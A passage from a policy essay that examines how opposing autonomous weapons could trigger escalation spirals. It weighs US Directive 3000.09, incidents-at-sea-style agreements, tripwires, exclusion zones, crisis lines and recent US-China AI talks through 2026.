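Even a good tester might lack grounds to reject the battery. Suppose American engineers run it against a simulated opponent that answers at 1.2, and the exchange escalates. The battery has still functioned as anticipated every time. The engineers' best argument for rejecting it would be that the directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. A ten-second limit would usefully restrain the escalation, but the directive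 lets the commander choose the limit.

The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. If A and B both followed the American rules, the fight in the strait would look like this:

| Step in the fight | Would senior officials have to review the system? |
|---|---|
| B's patrol drones jam the radar | Probably not. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, and it exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
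| A's air-defence battery fires at the drones | Probably not, if an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed installation |
| B's loitering munitions hit the radar | Yes |
| A's anti-ship battery fires at B's ships | Yes |

Each exception is sensible on its own, since a ship under missile attack can't wait for senior review and jamming kills nobody. But together they cover the two steps that started the fight. In 2023 the drafters also added an exception for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, so a drone that shoots back to protect another drone may not need senior review either. The testing rules still apply to exempt weapons. A supervisor must also be able to end an engagement even when nothing has failed, which is more than measure J provides, though it is doubtful that he would do so in time.

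These gaps probably exist because the directive is a management document. It helps officials decide which American weapons to build, and no office in the Pentagon can approve or reject an opponent's. Ignorance doesn't explain the gaps, since Michael Horowitz, who wrote *When Speed Kills*, was working at the Pentagon during the revision. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes him as saying that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound.

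### The American case: better information, fewer accidents

American officials responded to worries about escalation by arguing that good AI would make it less likely. The fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote predicts that better information will reach decision-makers faster and improve their decisions, which "could help avoid unintended escalation". In May 2023, two months before Pakistan's paper, Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that AI could give commanders the awareness they need to avoid unintended engagements and could help verify arms-control agreements.

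This is a serious argument, because more reliable warning systems could have prevented several of the Cold War's nuclear false alarms, and a reliable air-defense battery doesn't shoot down airliners. Good information also helps after a clash. If A's minister learns within minutes that the battery fired because it detected jamming, he can tell B's government before it decides how to respond.

The argument is that decision-makers get better information, but this doesn't apply to the minute in the strait when they were still waiting to hear what had happened. Faster information also has opposite effects on the two sides. If A can plan a strike in an hour instead of a day, A's leaders have more time to think and B's leaders have less warning.

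Reliability on each side can make a spiral worse. If each system in the two-system model randomly failed to reply one time in ten, and a single missed reply ended the exchange, only about 6 percent of exchanges would reach the 26 consecutive replies needed to pass 100 times the starting level. With perfectly reliable systems, all of them would. Militaries still need reliable missile defences, but making every military's AI more reliable won't necessarily make rivals more stable.

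### Endorsers without their rivals

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to Steene and Jenks. Three weeks later, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number at 47. Growth then slowed, and the total was 58 by the end of 2024.

Neither China nor Russia joined the Declaration. China had endorsed the Call to Action at the same summit where the United States launched the Declaration, so it apparently did not object to statements of principle in general. The list that the U.S. State Department (2023) published that November includes South Korea but not North Korea, and Kosovo but not Serbia. Greece and Türkiye are both on it, and both were also on the later list at A Coruña.

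The United States can carry out measures H to J and restrain its own automatic replies without China, but it can only guess how much restraint is needed. A Chinese endorsement would not have helped much with that, since endorsing states promise to release only "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures.

The endorsing states held their first plenary in March 2024, and their working groups took up testing, training and oversight. Steene and Jenks had described the purpose as sharing best practices and lessons learned. Such exchanges could help allies test their automated defences, but allies would learn little from them about how Chinese or Russian defences respond.

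### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Declaration's standing in Washington is now unclear. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, replaces the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security. It mentions neither the Declaration nor escalation. The United States also did not endorse the A Coruña text in February 2026, which suggests little interest in such statements. The memorandum still keeps some of the Declaration's substance by requiring AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable.

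The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Outside advice has mostly concerned definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* asks, for instance, whether a swarm sent to attack a tank formation may hunt the tanks individually once they scatter. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring more US military equipment under the directive, including some decision-support software, but the directive still would not cover an opponent's equipment.

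Competition is pushing the United States towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Robert Work raised the same possibility in 2016, but as a question for later. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

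The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Having more drones on patrol would increase the chances of an encounter like the one in the strait.

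The June memorandum provides a basis for a better rule. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor "the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct them, and an unwanted exchange of fire is more clearly an outcome than "unintended behavior". The memorandum also calls for an AI test range and directs intelligence agencies to study foreign AI that threatens the United States. The Pentagon could use that intelligence to build simulated opponents and run them against American systems on the range, which is the test A's engineers never did. The updated directive would then need to state that a runaway exchange counts as a failed test.

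## Measures that opposing states would have to take together

A state that tests its weapons against simulated opponents still has to guess how real opponents will respond, so some remedies need the opponent's cooperation. American researchers have proposed several, mostly adapted from the rules and hotlines that the United States and the Soviet Union used to avoid accidental war.

### Size, delay and interpretation

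A joint measure can make each response smaller, make it slower, or change what each side believes the other has just done.

In the two-system model, if both sides lower their multipliers from 1.2 to 0.9, the product *ab* falls from 1.44 to 0.81 and the exchange dies out.

Delay gives people time to step in, though it doesn't stop the growth. If both systems waited 30 seconds before each reply, a round trip would take 62 seconds instead of two, and the exchange would need more than 13 minutes to pass 100 times its starting level. A navy would not wait 30 seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, but it might agree to wait before striking back at the launcher, which is usually less urgent.

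In the model so far, each side measures the other's actions correctly. Suppose instead that two cautious systems each respond at 0.9 times their estimate of the other's action, but both overestimate it by half. Each system's effective multiplier is then 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, and the product of the two is about 1.82, so they escalate faster than the original pair. With correct estimates, the product is 0.81 and the exchange dies down. Sharing information can therefore end a spiral without restricting any weapon.

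### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were following each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave ships ways to signal what they were doing, and set up regular meetings between the navies. The navies also agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships.

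*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, CNAS, 2021) suggests an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same pattern, as an idea to study rather than a firm recommendation. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near each other, mainly at sea and in the air. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their officers would have a way to consult, possibly including a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but states would need to write it down so that each knew what to expect.

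Horowitz and Scharre warn that competing autonomous systems could react to each other and create "unexpected interactions or escalatory spirals", and that even systems that work properly could endanger stability.

An incidents agreement would mainly change how each state's software interprets the other's movements. If the rules require craft to stay 500 metres apart and signal before they turn, the software can classify a drone that does both as following the rules, without having to infer whether it is attacking.

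The rules would need to be more exact than those of 1972, which relied on captains' judgment. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that a human officer could follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but that no AI system could. Today's language models can at least interpret that sentence, but an air-defence battery that runs on thresholds still can't, so it needs rules that specify distances, speeds and signals. Software has the advantage of following a rule about distance every time, which a bored or angry captain might not do.

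They also cite maritime prize law, which dates from the 12th century. In wartime, warships and privateers (private ships that governments licensed to attack enemy trade) spent months out of contact with home, so governments set rules in advance on which ships they could attack, how to mark their own ships, and how to treat captured crews. Commanders of autonomous craft face a similar problem when they lose their data links.

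Even without an agreement, a state could announce that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired at. If every state did so and none of their craft fired first, the result might be stable. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "shoot-second posture". It would have prevented the fight in the strait, because A's battery fired at drones that had only jammed and scattered. But the rule only governs the opening shot. If a faulty sensor causes one anyway and the other side fires back, each side can truthfully say that the other has fired at it, and the rule does not limit the size of the replies.

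### One encounter at sea

In another hypothetical case, A and B each have an uncrewed patrol boat in the strait at night, two kilometres apart. B's boat swerves towards A's to avoid a fishing vessel.

Horowitz and Scharre do not specify detailed rules, so the ones here are invented. Both navies have agreed that their autonomous boats will broadcast a signal before a sharp turn and will not point gun-aiming (fire-control) radar at each other. A boat that comes under fire may shoot back once at whatever fired and must then withdraw until an officer takes over.

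| Seconds | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B's boat turns towards A's boat | B's boat signals that it is avoiding a collision, and turns |
| 2 | A's boat treats the fast approach as a possible attack and switches on its fire-control radar | A's boat receives the signal, leaves that radar off and moves away |
| 4 | B's boat detects the radar and launches a decoy drone | B's boat detects nothing unusual and returns to its course |
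| 7 | A's boat takes the decoy for a weapon and shoots it down | The boats are drawing apart |
| 9 | B's boat fires at A's boat | Nothing further happens |
| 15 | A's shore battery fires a missile at B's boat, and B's loitering munitions go after the battery | Nothing further happens |

The agreement prevents this fight by changing how A's software interprets the turn. The regular meetings might be even more useful than the signals, because A's officers could raise the encounter at the next meeting and B's engineers could then reprogram their boats to turn away from A's. Both sides would learn from a harmless incident how their systems react to each other, which neither could find out on its own test range.

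Suppose a fault makes A's boat fire anyway. The rules about signals and radar no longer help, but the limit of one reply does. B's boat shoots back once and withdraws. A's boat has come under fire too, so it may also reply once before withdrawing. The exchange ends after three shots. An agreement that covered only signals and manoeuvres, as the 1972 rules mostly did, would make fights rarer but would not limit one that had started.

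### Notification, markings and exclusion zones

Notification means telling the other side in advance where autonomous craft will operate and roughly what they will do. A might tell B that its shore battery will be in automatic mode from Monday and will treat jamming within 20 kilometres as an attack. B could then keep its drones further out or reprogram them not to jam. The notice changes how B interprets a radar lock, and it can also lead B to change the size of its response before any incident. CNAS describes a simpler version in which officers use a direct military channel to ask about a craft the other side has sent into a contested area.

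Markings would use paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous a craft is. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. Markings are easier to fake than missiles, however, so they are useful only if both sides have good reason to be truthful. Even an accurate marking can be misunderstood. Operators have misunderstood the autonomous modes of their own weapons, and a foreign officer trying to interpret a blue light at night is likely to do worse.

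Markings could also make clashes more common, a risk that Horowitz and Scharre don't discuss. If a light means "nobody aboard", the other side knows it can shoot without killing anyone. Of all these measures, marking looks the weakest on its own.

Exclusion zones keep autonomous craft out of agreed areas, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or disputed waters. They reduce the number of encounters and add delay because opposing craft start further apart. Two swarms that would meet in 10 seconds from 500 metres apart need nearly seven minutes if they start on either side of a 20-kilometre zone. A zone doesn't change how A's fixed shore battery behaves, though A could agree to keep it out of automatic mode unless something enters the zone.

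Zones are most needed where states disagree about who owns an area, but a government may fear that withdrawing its forces will weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect zones to work best where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have some military arrangements there. Excluding only autonomous craft would also help, because both governments could maintain a visible presence with crewed ships.

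### Crisis lines

In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. A hotline lets one government explain what happened before the other decides what it meant. India and Pakistan have one for the same reason.

States agreed at A Coruña to consider crisis communication, but a phone call is too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds. A hotline helps afterwards, when leaders decide whether to retaliate, and it is more useful when combined with a delay. If both sides' systems have to wait ten minutes before striking a target on land, officers have time to call the other side.

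Autonomous weapons might also keep attacking after leaders agree to stop. Horowitz and Scharre note that a government can't recall an autonomous craft that has lost its communications link. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans in the War of 1812, which the armies fought after a peace treaty because news of it travelled slowly. An incidents agreement could require any craft that loses contact to stop attacking after a fixed time. Commanders would dislike that rule because an enemy could halt their craft's attacks by jamming communications.

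### Escalation tripwires

In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created, supported an incidents agreement and proposed that the United States, Russia and China build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems. According to the report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, these would prevent automated escalation in specific scenarios unless a person intervened. The idea apparently came from arms control experts outside the commission, who had urged it to adopt tripwires in command-and-control systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

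The commissioners give no design beyond that, but a tripwire would presumably work like this:

1. The governments agree on a list of actions that no machine may take by itself, such as firing at a crewed ship, hitting a target on land or using a nuclear weapon.
2. Each side's engineers program its systems to check every planned action against the list.
3. When a planned action is on the list, the system holds back and asks an officer.
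4. The officer approves or refuses.

A tripwire caps the size of an automatic response and requires the system to wait for a human decision before escalating further. With tripwires in place, A's battery could still have shot down the two drones in the original fight in the strait. B's loitering munitions would then have needed human approval to hit a radar on land, and A's anti-ship battery would have needed it to fire at B's ships. B would have lost two drones, and the fight would probably have ended there unless an officer chose to continue it.

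A state could install a tripwire that makes its AI systems stop and ask an officer before continuing, but installing one alone is riskier than doing so jointly with its opponent. If the opponent's systems don't also stop, they can keep firing while the officer decides. In the flash crash, the halt that applied to every E-Mini trader worked better than the pauses that individual firms chose. Tripwires are therefore best tied to events that both sides can see, such as the first missile to land on shore, so that both sides' systems stop at about the same time.

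An enemy could exploit a known tripwire, as it could any known cap on responses. If state B knows that state A's systems will respond automatically at sea but not on land, B may attack on land and use the pause before A responds. An agreement can't remove this risk, but it helps a little by making clear that an attack that exploits the pause was deliberate.

The commissioners list "challenging and untested complexities of interaction" between weapon systems as a cause of unintended escalation, separately from systems that fail to perform as intended. They don't specify that the interacting systems belong to opponents, but they propose to address this risk in talks with Russia and China, where interactions between opposing systems would be the natural subject.

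### Secrecy, hidden software and cheating

Militaries have good reason to keep their rules of engagement secret, but an incidents agreement would require them to reveal only a few, such as how close the other side's forces may come. State A would not have to tell State B how its battery distinguishes a missile from clutter. States already reveal such rules when it suits them, because a warning that a ship will fire back works only if the other side hears it.

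Verifying software is harder. The commissioners write that states have no technical way to show each other whether a weapon is autonomous, and that inspectors would need access to its code at short notice, which no military is likely to allow. Horowitz and Scharre answer that rules about behaviour don't need such inspections. For example, B can see whether A's boat signals before it turns without reading the boat's code.

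This is a good answer for peacetime but a weaker one for a crisis, because a boat that has behaved well for a year may have a wartime mode that nobody outside A's navy has seen. It also reveals little about the limit of one reply, which B can't observe until someone shoots. The commissioners suggest that weapons could keep records that others can authenticate, and that inspectors could spot-check these when they suspect a violation. That would help investigators after a clash, but the technology was still a proposal in 2021.

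States may also have an incentive to cheat. Prize law broke down in the First World War because a submarine that surfaced to follow the rules could easily be sunk, while one that stayed hidden was very effective. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the best rules are those a state would harm itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. The rule about signalling a turn meets this standard in peacetime, since B gains nothing if A mistakes its boat for an attacker, but the limit of one reply does not, because in a real war the side that keeps shooting may win.

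A government might also bluff, claiming that its machines will retaliate automatically and that nobody can stop them, to frighten its rival. Horowitz and Scharre doubt that anyone would believe some of these threats. Still, a rival that half believed one might set its own systems to fire sooner. An article in Lawfare argues that lying is easier where a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still where no agreed rules exist. So an agreement that can't prevent cheating could still help other states identify it and object.

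Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology as well as rules. The commissioners note that the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A safer Soviet arsenal was in America's interest. The same reasoning would support giving a rival the design of a good tripwire. However, Horowitz and Scharre warn that help with testing and safety can also make an adversary's weapons more effective. A state would have to decide whether that was more dangerous than leaving those weapons less safe.

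### Restraint by one side, or a treaty

One side's restraint can damp a loop and prevent an endless spiral, but the damping may be slow. One reason for a state to seek an agreement is that restraint by both sides keeps the exchange smaller. Suppose B holds its multiplier at 0.8 while A stays at 1.2. If B opens at level 1, the exchange takes 34 seconds to fall below half its opening level. By the time it dies out, the two sides have fired a total of 55 times the opening level, and A has fired more than half of it. If A also comes down to 0.8, the exchange falls below half within four seconds and the total is only 5 times the opening level.

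A state can adopt unilateral limits immediately, without having to trust its opponents. A state that has tested such limits will also know what it can safely offer in a negotiation.

A treaty that required human control over each use of force would delay every cycle of action and response. It would also protect civilians, which an incidents agreement mostly would not. The clauses on human control in the Geneva text are much looser than such a requirement. Even a strict treaty would do little to prevent misinterpretation, because an officer can misread a turning boat just as software can. The treaty would also have to allow automatic missile defence or persuade navies to give it up.

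The commissioners opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that states had not agreed on a definition, that nobody could verify compliance, and that Russian or Chinese promises would probably be empty. The last objection seems to apply equally to the incidents agreement they supported, but compliance with that agreement would be easier to check. A state can see whether an opponent's boat keeps its distance, but it can't see whether a person approved the boat's last shot.

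An incidents agreement also needs only two signatures, so a third state can't block it the way any CCW party can block a treaty in Geneva. However, each pair of rivals has to negotiate its own, and the pairs that most need one tend to have the worst relations. States can pursue both approaches, but if the only concern is opposing systems reacting to each other, an agreement between rivals is the better fit.

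### UNIDIR's work

Most of these ideas began as American proposals. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already suggested Cold War confidence-building as a model for military AI. UNIDIR has tried to involve more countries. Kerstin Vignard, who led one of its teams, publicly discussed the subject with Horowitz in March 2021 (CNAS, *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021).

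In 2023 UNIDIR published a report by its researcher Ioana Puscas on the risks that confidence-building measures for AI might address. She separates risks in the technology, such as unsafe or insecure systems, from risks to global security, which include miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Her grouping is better than the one in the A Coruña text, which puts escalation next to bias. But it doesn't settle what causes escalation, so a state could address it with measures aimed only at nervous leaders.

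### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise does not cover conventional weapons. The commissioners had urged the United States to seek it three years earlier, when Chinese participants in unofficial talks were reluctant to say that their government would make it. The commissioners thought such a promise could calm both sides even though nobody could verify it, because a state that believes its rival has no automatic launch system has less reason to build one.

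In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November. According to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), InfoCom's Greek report on the White House announcement, the channel is meant to help defuse serious incidents. The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would share, or when it would open.

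Analysts expected the planned US-China AI incident channel to deal mainly with civilian AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson comes closest to military matters, saying that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders, but none of the three mentions two countries' drones shooting at each other.

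Treasury secretary Scott Bessent is in charge of the dialogue on the American side, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he set it up with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Both men usually handle trade, so the dialogue was probably not designed with naval encounters in mind. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He seems to have meant the two countries' political systems, though the phrase could also describe a flash war. The practical work he described was exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command.

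Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and this time discussed military AI, at least by the American account. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him giving a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

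The two versions would have very different effects. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would require a person to take part whenever an AI-controlled air defence fired, and neither navy is likely to have accepted that. The narrower version would not have stopped the fight in the strait, which was a series of small automatic responses with no major operation on either side. A government could also argue that a human was involved because an officer had switched the battery on.

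The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quotation doesn't mention the military. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details about their content or timing. The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes their joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and KJZZ reports that the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

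By late November 2026, the United States and China had apparently agreed on a principle for major military uses of AI, but there was no sign of rules for encounters between their autonomous craft. It is unclear whether the new dialogue held a formal session in Shenzhen or whether the incident channel will cover military systems.

The US and Chinese navies may be a better place to start. They already have a consultation agreement from 1998 and a 2014 memorandum on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. CNAS notes that incidents have continued despite both, so written rules are not enough. But similar agreements between India and China probably saved lives in 2020. They did not prevent a clash on the Himalayan border, but they limited how hard each side hit back, and the soldiers fought mostly without firearms. That same year, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of China proposed that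 the United States and China adopt confidence-building measures on military AI, and he too cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The navies could begin by adding a rule to the 2014 memorandum that uncrewed craft must not aim fire-control radar at the other side's ships or aircraft.
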